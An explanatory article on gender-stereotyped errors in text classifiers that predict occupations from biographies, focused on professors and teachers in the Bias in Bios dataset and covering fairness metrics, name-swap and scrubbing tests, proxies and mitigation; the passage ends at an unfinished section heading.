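# Gender stereotypes in AI-recommended occupations: errors in text classifiers and their effects on the people who use them

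## The task: telling professors from teachers by their biographies

Occupation classification is the task of predicting a person's job from a text about them. A program that does this is a text classifier, which assigns each text one label from a fixed list. The labels "professor" and "teacher" are useful for testing such programs for gender bias because biographies of the two groups share much of their vocabulary, and many people associate the first job with men and the second with women.

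An invented biography might read: "Anna Keller is a professor of education. She has taught for twelve years, works closely with students in the classroom and has published on how children learn to read." A classifier that receives only the second sentence could correctly label Keller a professor or wrongly label her a teacher. The wrong label would be a stereotype-consistent error, because it matches the stereotype that women are teachers and men are professors. Labelling a male secondary school teacher a professor is the same kind of error. Labelling a male professor a teacher is equally wrong, but it goes against the stereotype.

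One such error does not prove that the classifier is biased, since the sentence about Keller would puzzle a human reader too. Researchers need thousands of biographies to check whether the classifier labels women professors as teachers more often than it does men professors.

### Why anyone would predict an occupation

Recruiters searching for candidates online need to know what people currently do for work, as do employers who want their job advertisements to reach people in the right occupation. Some professional networking sites store this in a profile field, but elsewhere recruiters often have to browse candidates' own websites to find out, as De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues noted in *Bias in Bios* (2019). A classifier could automate that work.

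A person the software misclassifies receives no rejection letter. If it files Keller under "teacher", a university searching for professors of education never finds Keller's name, and the advertisement for the post goes to other people. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) describes this harm as systematic exclusion from exposure to relevant opportunities. A male teacher labelled a professor is harmed in the same way. He may gain status, if one assumes that professors rank higher, but he drops out of searches for the job he does.

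Both teams trained their own classifiers for research. Their results therefore bear on the method, and say less about any particular recruiting product.

### The Bias in Bios dataset

To study the problem, De-Arteaga and colleagues needed many biographies with known occupations. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with two capitalised words that looked like a name, followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the official US classification of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and merged a few, so that an economics professor counts as a professor. They removed duplicates by matching names and occupations.

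This left 397,340 biographies in English. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406. Half of the biographies have 72 tokens (roughly, words) or fewer, and the longest has 194.

The first sentence of each biography gives the person's occupation, which the researchers use as the correct answer. They then remove that sentence, and the classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest. In their example, the biography of a hypothetical registered nurse, Nancy Lee, still mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support, and the classifier should output "nurse". The researchers determine gender from the pronouns, since English biographies of this kind are usually written in the third person and nearly every one contains "he" or "she".

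Schoeffer and colleagues later used only the professors and teachers from this collection, for an experiment in which people made the final decision. Their subset has about seven professors for every teacher. Of the 118,215 professors, 55% are men, and of the 16,221 teachers, 60% are women.

### How a text classifier works

Developers train this kind of classifier on examples labeled with the correct answers instead of writing rules for it. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. The developers then test the program on examples held back from training, because it might do well on the training examples just by memorizing their peculiarities. De-Arteaga and colleagues used 65% of the biographies for training, 25% for testing, and 10% for validation, the step in which developers usually compare settings before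 the final test. They split each occupation in these proportions so that even the rarer ones had enough biographies in every part.

A computer also needs the text in the form of numbers. The team tried three ways of doing this.

The simplest way to represent a biography is as a bag of words. The researchers record a 1 for each vocabulary word that occurs in the biography and a 0 for each that does not, ignoring word order. Logistic regression then gives each word a weight for each occupation, positive if the word counts towards that occupation and negative if it counts against. To score a biography, the program adds the weights of the words that occur to a constant and turns the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). It repeats this for all 28 occupations, each time setting one against the rest, and chooses the occupation with the highest score.

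Suppose a toy classifier with only two labels has learned these weights for "professor" as against "teacher": +0.9 for "published", −0.6 for "students", −0.2 for "classroom", and zero for everything else. Keller's sum is +0.1, which gives "professor" a probability of about 52%, and she gets the right label. If "she" has a weight of −0.3, the sum falls to −0.2, the probability falls to 45%, and the label changes to "teacher". If "he" has a weight of +0.3, the same sentence about a man gives a sum of +0.4 and a probability of 60%. Pronoun weights this small can change the label of a borderline biography, but not of one full of references to laboratories and research grants.

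A classifier can learn such a weight from its training data without a developer putting it there. By the percentages Schoeffer and colleagues give, about 15% of the women in their subset are teachers, against about 9% of the men. "She" is therefore weak evidence for "teacher", and a training procedure designed only to match the answers will tend to use it unless other words already carry the same information.

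The second method replaces each word with a word embedding, a list of numbers that a separate program has computed from a huge amount of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so "physician" lies close to "doctor". De-Arteaga and colleagues took ready-made embeddings, averaged them over the words in a biography, and applied logistic regression to the average. This helps the classifier apply evidence about one word to words with similar embeddings, but it also makes gender harder to isolate, because the numbers for an ordinary word may partly reflect whether writers tend to use it about women or about men.

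Their third classifier is a neural network, which chains together more calculations and has many more adjustable numbers. It starts from the same embeddings but keeps the order of the words. It processes the biography once in each direction, updating a running summary of the text at each word. It then computes an attention weight for every position, which sets how much the summary at that position contributes to the prediction, and turns the weighted sum of the summaries into a probability for each of the 28 occupations. The researchers chose a fairly simple network so that they could inspect these weights. All three classifiers are small by current standards, but the bag-of-words has the advantage over larger models that anyone can look up the weight it gives to "she".

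### The stereotype and the workforce

Calling an error stereotype-consistent requires some evidence that the stereotype exists. The usual reference is JoAnn Miller and Marilyn Chamberlin's "Women Are Teachers, Men Are Professors", published in *Teaching Sociology* in 2000, which examined sociology students' beliefs about their instructors' education. According to the abstract in the Wabash Center's *Women are Teachers, Men are Professors* (2017), the students overestimated the education of male graduate instructors and underestimated that of women, even women who were full professors. A later paper on student ratings, *Exploring Bias in Student Evaluations*, cites the study as evidence that students tend to call women teachers and men professors.

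This evidence is enough to show that computer scientists did not make up the association. But it is 25 years old and concerns students of one subject, so it is a poor guide to how strong the stereotype is now or how widely people outside universities share it.

The official US figures fit the stereotype only in part. School teaching is largely women's work: the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* puts women at 79.2% of elementary and middle school teachers in 2025. But it also puts them at 52.3% of postsecondary teachers, a slight majority. (The 2025 averages leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey.)

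Women's share of faculty posts falls as rank rises. Among full-time faculty in fall 2023, women made up 37% of full professors, 48% of associate professors and 55% of assistant professors, according to counts from the National Center for Education Statistics (2024). *Data Snapshot*, from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), covers a slightly different set of institutions and reports almost the same shares for full and assistant professors. It also reports that women hold 58.6% of full-time instructor posts, which rank below assistant professor. The stereotype of the professor as a man is therefore fairly accurate for full professors but inaccurate for the junior ranks.

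| Group | Number of people | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors in the biographies | 118,215 | 45% | Schoeffer and colleagues |
| Full professors, US, 2023 | 192,300 | 37% | National Center for Education Statistics |
| Associate professors, US, 2023 | 162,356 | 48% | National Center for Education Statistics |
| Assistant professors, US, 2023 | 179,554 | 55% | National Center for Education Statistics |
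| Postsecondary teachers, US, 2025 | 1,058,000 | 52.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Teachers in the biographies | 16,221 | 60% | Schoeffer and colleagues |
| Secondary school teachers, US, 2025 | 790,000 | 56.5% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Elementary and middle school teachers, US, 2025 | 3,511,000 | 79.2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Preschool and kindergarten teachers, US, 2025 | 644,000 | 97.1% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

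Women are 45% of the professors in the biographies, close to the official figure of about 46% for the three professorial ranks combined. The teachers do not match the official counts, because the share of women among them is far below that in elementary schools, though close to that in secondary schools.

### Limits of the dataset

People with biographies on the web are not a representative sample of the workforce, and the mismatch among teachers is one example of this wider problem. The biographies include seven professors for every teacher, while the 2025 employment figures show about five school teachers for every postsecondary teacher. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 25.9% of those in the 2025 figures, though some of that difference may reflect the years between the two.

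De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the demographics differ and doubt that this undermines their findings. That seems right for the question they asked, which was whether classifiers trained on such text make unequal errors. Applying an error rate from these biographies to the applicants for a real job would be riskier, because the mix of occupations, and of men and women within them, may be quite different.

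A more serious difficulty with this pair is that the line between the two occupations is unclear. The correct answer in the dataset is whichever title appears in the first sentence of the biography, and people use these titles loosely. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Characteristics of Postsecondary Faculty* (2024) counts instructors, lecturers and adjunct professors alongside the regular ranks, and a lecturer at a small college might reasonably use either title. Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction can be ambiguous, and they asked participants in their experiment how they understood it.

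Some of the errors researchers count therefore reflect disagreement over what "professor" and "teacher" mean. These ambiguous cases would add noise but not bias if they were spread evenly between men and women, but the figures on rank suggest they may not be. Women hold more of the junior posts, and if biographies from those posts focus more on teaching and less on research, a classifier that ignored gender could still label women professors as teachers more often than men. The dataset does not record rank, so researchers cannot tell from its labels alone whether such a gap comes from the classifier's use of gender or from differences in rank.

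De-Arteaga and colleagues assume that most subjects wrote their own biographies or left it to someone who knew them, but they cannot be sure. If women's and men's biographies differ in wording, the cause could be how people present themselves, how others describe them, or real differences of specialisation within an occupation. An employer who wanted to fix the problem would need to know which of these it was.

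The dataset has only two genders because the researchers inferred gender from "he" and "she". It leaves out the biographies of people who use other pronouns, and the researchers say that a binary model erases people who do not fit it. The AAUP points out that the federal survey behind the faculty figures has the same gap. Neither source can show how often a classifier misclassifies the occupation of a non-binary professor.

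## Counting errors by gender on labelled biographies

Training a classifier for accuracy can be enough to make it produce stereotype-consistent errors. Schoeffer and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of professors and teachers and kept the gender shares of the full collection, in which women are 45% of the professors and 60% of the teachers. In such a sample, the probability that a person is a professor is 58% given only the word "he" (0.55 / (0.55 + 0.40)) and 43% given only "she" (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.60)).

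The pronoun multiplies the odds of professor based on the rest of the biography by 1.375 (0.55/0.40) for a man and by 0.75 (0.45/0.60) for a woman. This is correct as long as women's and men's biographies within each occupation otherwise use the same words. If the other words put the probability of professor between about 42% and 57%, the pronoun determines the label, professor for a man and teacher for a woman. Anna Keller's sentence, at 52% without its pronoun, falls in this range. Logistic regression adds the logarithms of odds instead of multiplying odds, so the two multipliers become weights of +0.32 and −0.29, about the same as the weights for "he" and "she" in the toy classifier.

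Suppose 1,000 biographies, half of professors and half of teachers, contain no useful evidence of occupation except the pronoun. Random guessing would get about 500 right. Labelling all 475 men as professors and all 525 women as teachers gets 575 right, so a training procedure that counts only correct answers will favour this rule. All 425 errors match the stereotype, with 225 women professors labelled as teachers and 200 men teachers labelled as professors.

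### What to count

De-Arteaga and colleagues measure such errors with the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. They compute it separately for women and men:

TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y)

Here Y is the person's true occupation, Ŷ is the predicted one and G is gender. The TPR gender gap for an occupation is the rate for women minus the rate for men:

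Gap(y) = TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y)

A negative gap means that the classifier misses women in that occupation more often than men.

Schoeffer and colleagues count the errors instead. They write FP for the share of professors wrongly labelled teachers and FT for the share of teachers wrongly labelled professors, with a subscript for gender. (FP does not mean "false positive" here, as it would in most statistics books.) Their two error-rate disparities are:

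Professor → teacher: |FP_W − FP_M|

Teacher → professor: |FT_W − FT_M|

If the only labels are professor and teacher, the classifier labels every professor it misses as a teacher, so the disparity is the absolute value of the TPR gender gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues used 28 labels, so the classifier could also label a professor as a psychologist or a journalist, and we can't tell from the gap for professors how many were labelled as teachers.

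The following table shows an invented classifier tested on 100 people of each kind.

| Group (100 people each) | Labelled professor | Labelled teacher | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women professors | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Men professors | 92 | 8 | 92% |
| Women teachers | 8 | 92 | 92% |
| Men teachers | 20 | 80 | 80% |

The classifier labels 172 of the 200 women and 172 of the 200 men correctly, so its accuracy is 86% for both. An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss that the TPR gender gap is −12 points for professors and +12 points for teachers, and that 40 of the 56 errors are stereotype-consistent.

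*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives two standard definitions of fairness that correspond to these gaps. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates for the outcome people prefer, such as getting a loan or a promotion. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so in the two-label task, women and men teachers must be equally likely to be labelled "professor". The invented classifier fails both. Equalized odds seems to fit this task better, because equal opportunity depends on deciding that "professor" is the label people want, and being mislabelled "professor" harms male teachers too.

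Demographic parity, an alternative measure, ignores the true occupation and requires the classifier to give the label "professor" to the same share of women as of men. The invented classifier gives that label to 44% of women and 56% of men. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor. In the balanced sample, 43% of the women and 58% of the men are professors, so a perfect predictor would fail the test. Measures of this kind are still in use. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose among competing classifiers while they are in service, and for tasks with many labels they compare the distributions of predicted labels between groups. Their method also accepts equalized odds, which would be safer for biographies.

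Recruiters may care more about precision, the share of people with a given label who do that job. In the invented table, 80 of the 88 women labelled professors are professors (91%), against 92 of the 112 men (82%). The "professor" label is more reliable for women, even though the classifier misses more women professors. This can happen when a classifier requires more evidence to label a woman a professor, because it then misses more women professors but is right more often about the women it does label. A vendor advertising the precision figure and an overlooked woman professor complaining about the TPR would both be telling the truth.

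### The gaps across 28 occupations

De-Arteaga and colleagues first tested their classifiers on biographies with names and pronouns left in. When they plotted the TPR gender gap for each occupation against the share of women in it, the two rose together. The correlation was 0.85 for the bag of words, 0.86 for the averaged word embeddings and 0.82 for the neural network, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. In occupations dominated by one gender, the classifiers tended to miss people of the other gender more often.

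The base-rate mechanism predicts this result, which held for three different ways of turning text into numbers. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) found much the same with a classifier built on RoBERTa, a larger language model already trained on general text. The correlation was 0.78, and the absolute values of the gaps summed to 2.35, an average of about 8 percentage points per occupation.

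There is less evidence about professors and teachers. De-Arteaga and colleagues plot the gaps for these two occupations but do not print the values. Schoeffer and colleagues cite their work as evidence of disparities in both. The general trend suggests modest gaps, since women make up 45% of professors and 60% of teachers, towards the middle of a range from 10% for rappers to 93% for dietitians. But a correlation of 0.85 accounts for only about 72% of the variation between occupations, so any one occupation may differ from the trend.

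A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps. If every gap shrank to a tenth of its value, the correlation would stay at 0.85 while most of the harm disappeared. We need the rates themselves to know how many women professors a classifier misses.

Even the rates are uncertain for small groups. Women are 9.69% of the 1,406 rappers, so the test quarter of the data has only about 34 women rappers. If their true TPR were 70%, chance could move the measured rate by 15 points in either direction. For the roughly 13,000 women professors in the test data, the same margin is under one point. The professor and teacher gaps are therefore among the most precisely measured in the dataset, which is one good reason to study this pair even if its gaps are not the widest.

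### Summing up many gaps in one number

Researchers who compare many classifiers usually want one score for each. *What's in a Name?* (2019) uses the root mean square of the gaps, which is the square root of the average squared gap across all occupations. It also reports the largest single gap to show the worst case. In the invented table, the gaps are −12 and +12 points, so their root mean square is 12 points, while their plain average is zero.

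Squaring the gaps stops them from cancelling out but removes their direction, as does the absolute value in the error-rate disparity. A second classifier that found 92% of women professors and 80% of men professors, with the rates for teachers also reversed, would get exactly the same scores as the first, even though most of its errors would go against the stereotype. An absolute value also cannot fall below zero, so in a small sample a classifier with equal underlying error rates for women and men will nearly always show some disparity. Researchers who want to make claims about stereotypes should publish the signed gap for each occupation next to any summary.

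*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tests language models after repeated training on machine-written text. It averages the squared gaps and also measures a signed difference in the likelihood that a model assigns to women's and men's biographies. The models choose between two occupations at a time, presented in random order. This is easier than choosing among 28, so the paper's gaps are not directly comparable with those of De-Arteaga and colleagues.

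Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, divide women's TPR by men's instead of subtracting one from the other. The same 12-point gap gives a ratio of 0.87 when the rates are 80% and 92%, but 0.45 when they are 10% and 22%. Comparing misses makes the disparity look larger even in the first case, where the classifier misses 20% of women and 8% of men, a ratio of 2.5.

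Overall accuracy by gender is the least informative summary. *MABEL* (2022) rejects it for this dataset because it ignores how uneven the occupations are. If the invented classifier's four rates stay the same but the sample has the collection's own proportions, about seven professors for every teacher, its accuracy becomes 82% for women and 91% for men. The accuracy changes only because professors count for more, and among professors the classifier does worse with women.

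*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, on a reduced version of the biographies. Accuracy was higher for women (76.39%) than for men (69.16%), and the overall TPR gap was 6.05 points. The root mean square of the gaps across occupations was 28.50 points, so the gap in at least one occupation must have been that large or larger. The overall figures don't show this, though part of it may be noise, since a reduced dataset has fewer people in the rare groups.

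### The test sample and the threshold

Orgad and Belinkov checked how much each measure depends on the mix of people in the test data. They trained one classifier and tested it on the original test set, on a version with biographies removed so that every occupation had equal numbers of women and men, and on a version that reached the same balance by repeating biographies.

| Measure | Original test set | Balanced by repeating | Balanced by removing |
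|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of TPR gaps with share of women | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of precision gaps with share of women | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

The TPR results barely changed, because the TPR is calculated separately for women and men in each occupation and does not depend on their relative numbers. The precision results changed sign. In the original data most nurses are women, so a woman labelled a nurse usually is one. When the test set has equal numbers of male and female nurses, the classifier's tendency to label women as nurses produces more false labels for women, and precision for them falls.

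Separation measures how much predictions depend on gender among people with the same true occupation, the same idea as equalized odds. Sufficiency measures how much the true occupation depends on gender among people with the same predicted occupation. Both scores changed severalfold, and sufficiency rose or fell depending on how the researchers had balanced the data. Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets and more than one measure. In their review of 36 papers on gender bias, most of those that measured bias in a practical task used three measures or fewer, typically without explaining the choice. Balanced data are suitable for finding out what a classifier learned in training, but not for predicting its errors on a particular employer's applicants.

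The TPR does, however, change with the threshold, the probability above which the classifier predicts "professor", and with the proportion of professors in the training data. A simple calculation shows by how much. It assumes that the evidence from all the words except the pronoun follows a bell curve in each occupation, identical for women and men, and that this evidence alone would identify 84% of professors and 84% of teachers. With equal numbers of professors and teachers and a threshold of 50%, adding the pronoun creates a TPR gender gap of −7 points for professors and +7 for teachers, but raises overall accuracy by only 0.3 of a percentage point.

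With seven professors per teacher in the training data, the gap for professors shrinks to −2 points and the gap for teachers grows to +12. The classifier requires strong evidence to label someone a teacher, and it correctly identifies only 44% of the men teachers and 56% of the women. Lowering the original classifier's threshold for predicting "professor" from 50% to 12% would have the same effect. A developer could therefore make the professor gap look small by widening the teacher gap, so a published gap is incomplete without the class proportions and the threshold used.

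Hardt and colleagues use this sensitivity to equalize error rates. They leave the trained classifier unchanged and choose a separate threshold for each group. In the calculation above, the threshold for predicting "professor" would be slightly lower for women and slightly higher for men, which cancels out the pronoun's effect. This method needs no retraining, but the operator has to know the gender of everyone the system scores and treat people differently because of it. Some employers would be reluctant to do either.

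### Why a gap does not identify its cause

None of these measures shows that gender caused an error. Suppose a classifier does not use gender but recognises 95% of professors whose biographies focus on research and 65% of those whose biographies focus on teaching. If half of the women professors and a tenth of the men have teaching-focused biographies, the classifier recognises 80% of the women and 92% of the men, the same figures as in the invented table. The difference in specialisation here is deliberately large, and a smaller one would produce a smaller gap.

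The gap would measure a real harm even if women lost out because of their specialism. Removing pronouns would not help these women, but better examples of teaching-focused professors in the training data might.

Hardt and colleagues proved that this ambiguity can remain however many people a test includes. They constructed two situations. In one, the score combines a relevant signal with the person's group membership, so two people with the same signal get different scores if they belong to different groups. In the other, the score is a single relevant quantity, such as wealth in a loan decision, which happens to differ between the groups. They chose the numbers so that true outcomes, group membership and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both situations. Any test that uses only these three things, including the TPR gender gap and all the alternatives above, must therefore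 give the same result for both. Even when the features themselves are available, telling the situations apart requires assumptions about what the features mean and what causes what.

An experiment by Baksi and colleagues suggests that the base-rate mechanism is only part of the explanation. They took BERT, a language model trained on general text, and trained it further on biographies with the pronouns deleted. The share of women in each occupation in those biographies explained the TPR ratios better than the gender associations BERT already had, which fits the mechanism. But when they balanced the numbers of women and men in each occupation and trained again, the ratios hardly changed. If unequal shares were the only cause, the ratios should have moved towards 1. Baksi and colleagues attribute this result to other words that reflect gender. Differences in specialisation could also contribute,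 since removing biographies until the numbers match doesn't make the remaining women's and men's biographies alike.

To test whether gender itself matters, researchers have to keep the biography fixed and change only what indicates gender. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, did this with first names. They took 135 women's and 135 men's biographies from each of the 28 occupations, with names and pronouns already blanked out, and inserted each of 470 first names in turn. They asked four open language models for the person's occupation, using more than 3.5 million prompts per model. For each name, they calculated the TPR in each occupation and compared it with the share of people with that name who are women.

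With Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was −0.55 for pastors and 0.68 for dietitians. The model recognised pastors more often under men's names and dietitians more often under women's. One biography, of a pastor who writes devotional books for sports fans, got the label "pastor" under the names Luis and Logan and "journalist" under Alejandra and Khadijah. Specialisation cannot explain this, because the text was the same every time. Names also carry other information, such as ethnicity and how common the name is. All four models are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and An and colleagues leave open whether larger models would show the same pattern.

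## Tests that remove or swap the signs of gender

The name experiment by An and colleagues is a recent form of a test that De-Arteaga and colleagues ran on their own classifiers in 2019. In the biographies held back for testing, De-Arteaga's team deleted each person's first name and swapped pronouns and titles for those of the other gender, so that "she" became "he" and "Mr" became "Ms". They left every other word alone and ran the trained classifiers again, so the altered words must have caused any change in the predictions.

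They liken this swap test to an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, varied only the names, and measured how often employers invited the applicants to interview. A classifier is easier to test than an employer because a researcher can give it both versions of a biography and compare the answers directly, while an employer who received one résumé under two names would notice.

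In the toy classifier, Anna Keller's sentence has a 45% probability of "professor" with "she" and 60% with "he", so the swap would change her label from teacher to professor. Most real biographies are further from the boundary between two labels. The swap changed 5.5% of predictions for the bag of words, 12.2% for the averaged word embeddings and 4.6% for the neural network. On a test set of 99,335 biographies, that is about 5,500, 12,100 and 4,600 people. These counts include changes from a right label to a wrong one and from one wrong label to another, so they measure how often the words affect the prediction rather than how many errors they cause. The missing first name may also explain some of the changes.

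To find out which mistakes the words cause, De-Arteaga and colleagues picked out the biographies that the bag-of-words classifier got wrong as written but right after the swap. Among women, the largest percentage is for rappers labelled models (14.7%), followed by pastors labelled teachers (8.5%). Among men, it is for paralegals labelled attorneys (7.1%).

These percentages don't fit the paper's definition, which makes each one a share of the people in an occupation whose biographies are classified correctly only after the swap. For men who teach yoga, the largest share is 3.3%, and there are only 27 possible wrong labels, so the shares cannot add up to 100% as the definition requires. The numbers make more sense as shares of all the women or men in the occupation. In that case, the 14.7% for women rappers would be five of the roughly 34 in the test data, and the most striking pair in the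 study would be based on five people.

The classifier mislabeled women surgeons and women software engineers as professors, and also men dietitians. Women are 45% of professors, compared with 14.6% of surgeons and 93% of dietitians, so the women surgeons were given a label with a higher share of women and the men dietitians one with a lower share, as the base-rate mechanism predicts. The professor and teacher pair is not among the top five for women or for men, perhaps because the shares of women in the two occupations, 45% and 60%, are much closer together.

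The swap shows only what the classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish this from what it would predict if the person were of the other gender. If Keller had been a man, he might have specialised in another subject, held other posts or described the same work differently, and there is no way to know what that biography would say. The swap also leaves other clues to gender in place, such as a mention of a husband. A classifier could therefore do well on the swap test and still treat women and men differently because of the rest of the text.

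### Deleting the signs of gender

Scrubbing goes further than swapping because the classifier never sees the words, even in training. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms", and all forms of "he" and "she" from the biographies, then retrained their three classifiers. Accuracy stayed roughly the same and the TPR gender gaps shrank. But the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74 for the bag of words, from 0.86 to 0.71 for the averaged embeddings and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the neural network.

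The correlations understate how much scrubbing helped because they ignore the size of the gaps. *What's in a Name?* reports those sizes for another bag-of-words classifier. Scrubbing cut the root mean square of the gaps from 17.3 to 11.1 percentage points and the largest gap from 51.1 to 38.5 points, while the average TPR across occupations fell only from 78.8% to 78.5%. This is a good result for a step that takes a few lines of code, but in at least one occupation the classifier still correctly identifies people of one gender far more often than the other.

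Scrubbing would remove the gaps completely if women's and men's biographies in the same occupation differed only in the deleted words. The scrubbed texts would then look alike, so any classifier would recognise the same share of women as of men. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether this was so by training classifiers to guess gender from scrubbed biographies. They kept the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 women and 1,000 men in the training data and drew 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each occupation, 42,000 people in all. Every occupation was evenly split, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising nurses and guessing that they were women.

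The bag-of-words classifier guessed gender correctly for 65.5% of people and the neural network for 68.2%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This suggests that men's and women's biographies differ even after scrubbing. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain that hides musicians at orchestra auditions. Orchestras often put down a carpet as well, because the sound of a candidate's shoes can reveal their gender.

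### Proxies

A proxy is a word that can indicate a person's gender even after the explicit signs of gender are removed. *What's in a Name?* gives the example of softball. A mention of coding in a biography should count towards "software engineer", but there is no good reason for a mention of softball to count against it. A classifier may still learn to count softball against it if women mention softball more often and most software engineers in the training data are men.

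De-Arteaga and colleagues used the attention weights of their neural networks to look for proxies for gender. They first took the network that predicted gender from scrubbed text and added up its weights for each word. Across several runs, "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" were consistently the strongest candidates. They then compared the weights for these words in the network that predicts occupation, with and without scrubbing.

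The attention weights for "women" rose in every occupation after scrubbing, and those for the other candidate words also rose. This suggests that the network relies more on other signs of gender when the pronouns are missing. The evidence is indirect, because a large attention weight does not show whether a word made the network more or less likely to predict an occupation.

The researchers also found a problem with scrubbing the training data but not the texts classified later. When they gave unscrubbed biographies to the network trained on scrubbed ones, it put much more weight on "she" than the network trained on unscrubbed ones did. They attribute this to the word embeddings. The network had learned to use words whose embeddings resemble that of "she", so it treated "she" itself as a strong version of the same signal.

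To remove the proxies too, Baksi and colleagues searched the vocabulary of the biographies for words whose BERT embeddings are close to those of "he" or "she", deleted the top 75 and retrained the model. The gaps shrank in every occupation. Choosing the words by how far each one lies along a "gender direction" in the embeddings worked about as well.

Deleting a longer list of words would not completely solve the problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word in their vocabulary by frequency and correlation with gender, and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible. Some of these words are also relevant evidence about the job. "Women" in the biography of a historian of women's suffrage should count towards "professor", and deleting it could make the classifier miss more of the people the deletion was meant to help.

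### Fairness through unawareness

Scrubbing is based on the idea that a decision is fair if whoever makes it does not know the person's gender. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. It is neither sufficient nor necessary for equal error rates.

Gaps remain after scrubbing, so scrubbing is not enough. It would fail even if it removed every proxy for gender, because the groups can still differ in ways that matter for the job, such as how many of their members focus on teaching.

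A classifier can use gender without producing a gap in error rates between women and men. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their network still gave some weight to the word "women" in occupations with little or no gap. Using gender can even close a gap, as with the separate thresholds for women and men that Hardt and colleagues proposed to equalise error rates.

*What's in a Name?* points out that anti-discrimination law limits the use of attributes such as gender in employment, even to reduce bias. An employer might therefore have to remove signs of gender from applications and accept unequal error rates that a classifier that used gender could have avoided.

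### What a name changes inside a language model

Users of a language model cannot remove the names and pronouns from the text it was trained on. An and colleagues instead added a first name to each biography after such signs of gender had been removed. They chose names ranging from almost entirely male to almost entirely female in US records, including ambiguous ones, and spread them across four racial and ethnic groups.

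In one of their examples, the text describes a dietitian who coaches clients in nutrition, and makes the person's gender clear by mentioning that they blog about pregnancy and becoming a new mom. Llama-3.1-8B's label still changed with the name. It labelled the person a personal trainer under the names Duc, Hunter and Dakota, and a dietitian under Ivory, Laquinta and Bonnie.

An and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each word, and copied each sentence with the other word of the pair swapped in. They averaged the numbers the model computes for each word across these sentences, then found the single direction along which the two words in each pair differ most. This gender direction accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation in the four models, far more than any direction for random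 pairs of words in Llama.

To check whether the direction captures gender, they reduced each first name to one number, its position along the direction, and used it to predict whether most people with that name are women. For Llama, these predictions were 75.2% accurate, compared with 75.5% using the name's full list of numbers and 47.1% using a random direction.

With this tool they could compare what happens inside the model with what comes out. For each occupation they measured two correlations:

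- between the share of women among people with a name and the TPR under that name
- between the name's position along the gender direction and the probability the model gave to the correct occupation

If the internal representation of gender causes the biased predictions, occupations that rank high on one correlation should also rank high on the other. The two rankings agreed moderately in Llama (rank correlation 0.61) and more strongly in the other models, Mistral-7B (0.76), OLMo-7B (0.86) and Phi-3.5-mini (0.90).

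But the internal measure missed some occupations with biased predictions, such as nurse and journalist, and flagged others whose predictions were not biased, such as physician and accountant. An auditor would still have to test the predictions directly.

A stated occupation can also change the gender a model associates with a name. When An and colleagues told a model that someone with a given name was a nurse, its representation of the name shifted towards female, and it became more likely to answer that the person was female. A typically male occupation had the opposite effect. Representations of ambiguous names shifted the most, while those of strongly male or female names mostly stayed in place, except in OLMo. A classifier built on such a model may therefore have trouble separating gender from occupation.

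### Removing gender from the classifier

If cleaning the text is not enough, researchers can try to clean the classifier. The oldest of the methods here changes how it learns. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are poor. *What's in a Name?* adds a penalty to it:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers averaged the word embeddings of each person's first and last names to get a name embedding, which they used to compute the penalty. In one version, they grouped the names into clusters and penalised differences between clusters in the average probability the classifier gave to people's true occupations. In the other, they penalised the covariance (the tendency to vary together) between the probability for each person's true occupation and that person's name embedding.

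The method uses names only during training and requires no data on gender, which suits companies that do not or are not allowed to record it. But it achieved little on the biographies. The better version lowered the root mean square gap from 17.3 to 16.5 points, while deleting names and pronouns lowered it to 11.1. Deleting them and also applying the penalty lowered it only to 10.7.

The researchers attributed this to overfitting. With more than 11,000 words in the vocabulary, the classifier had enough weights to satisfy the penalty on the training biographies without changing much on new ones. The gap on the training biographies fell to 5 points. On a dataset of incomes with far fewer attributes, the covariance version cut the gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points.

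### Erasing a direction

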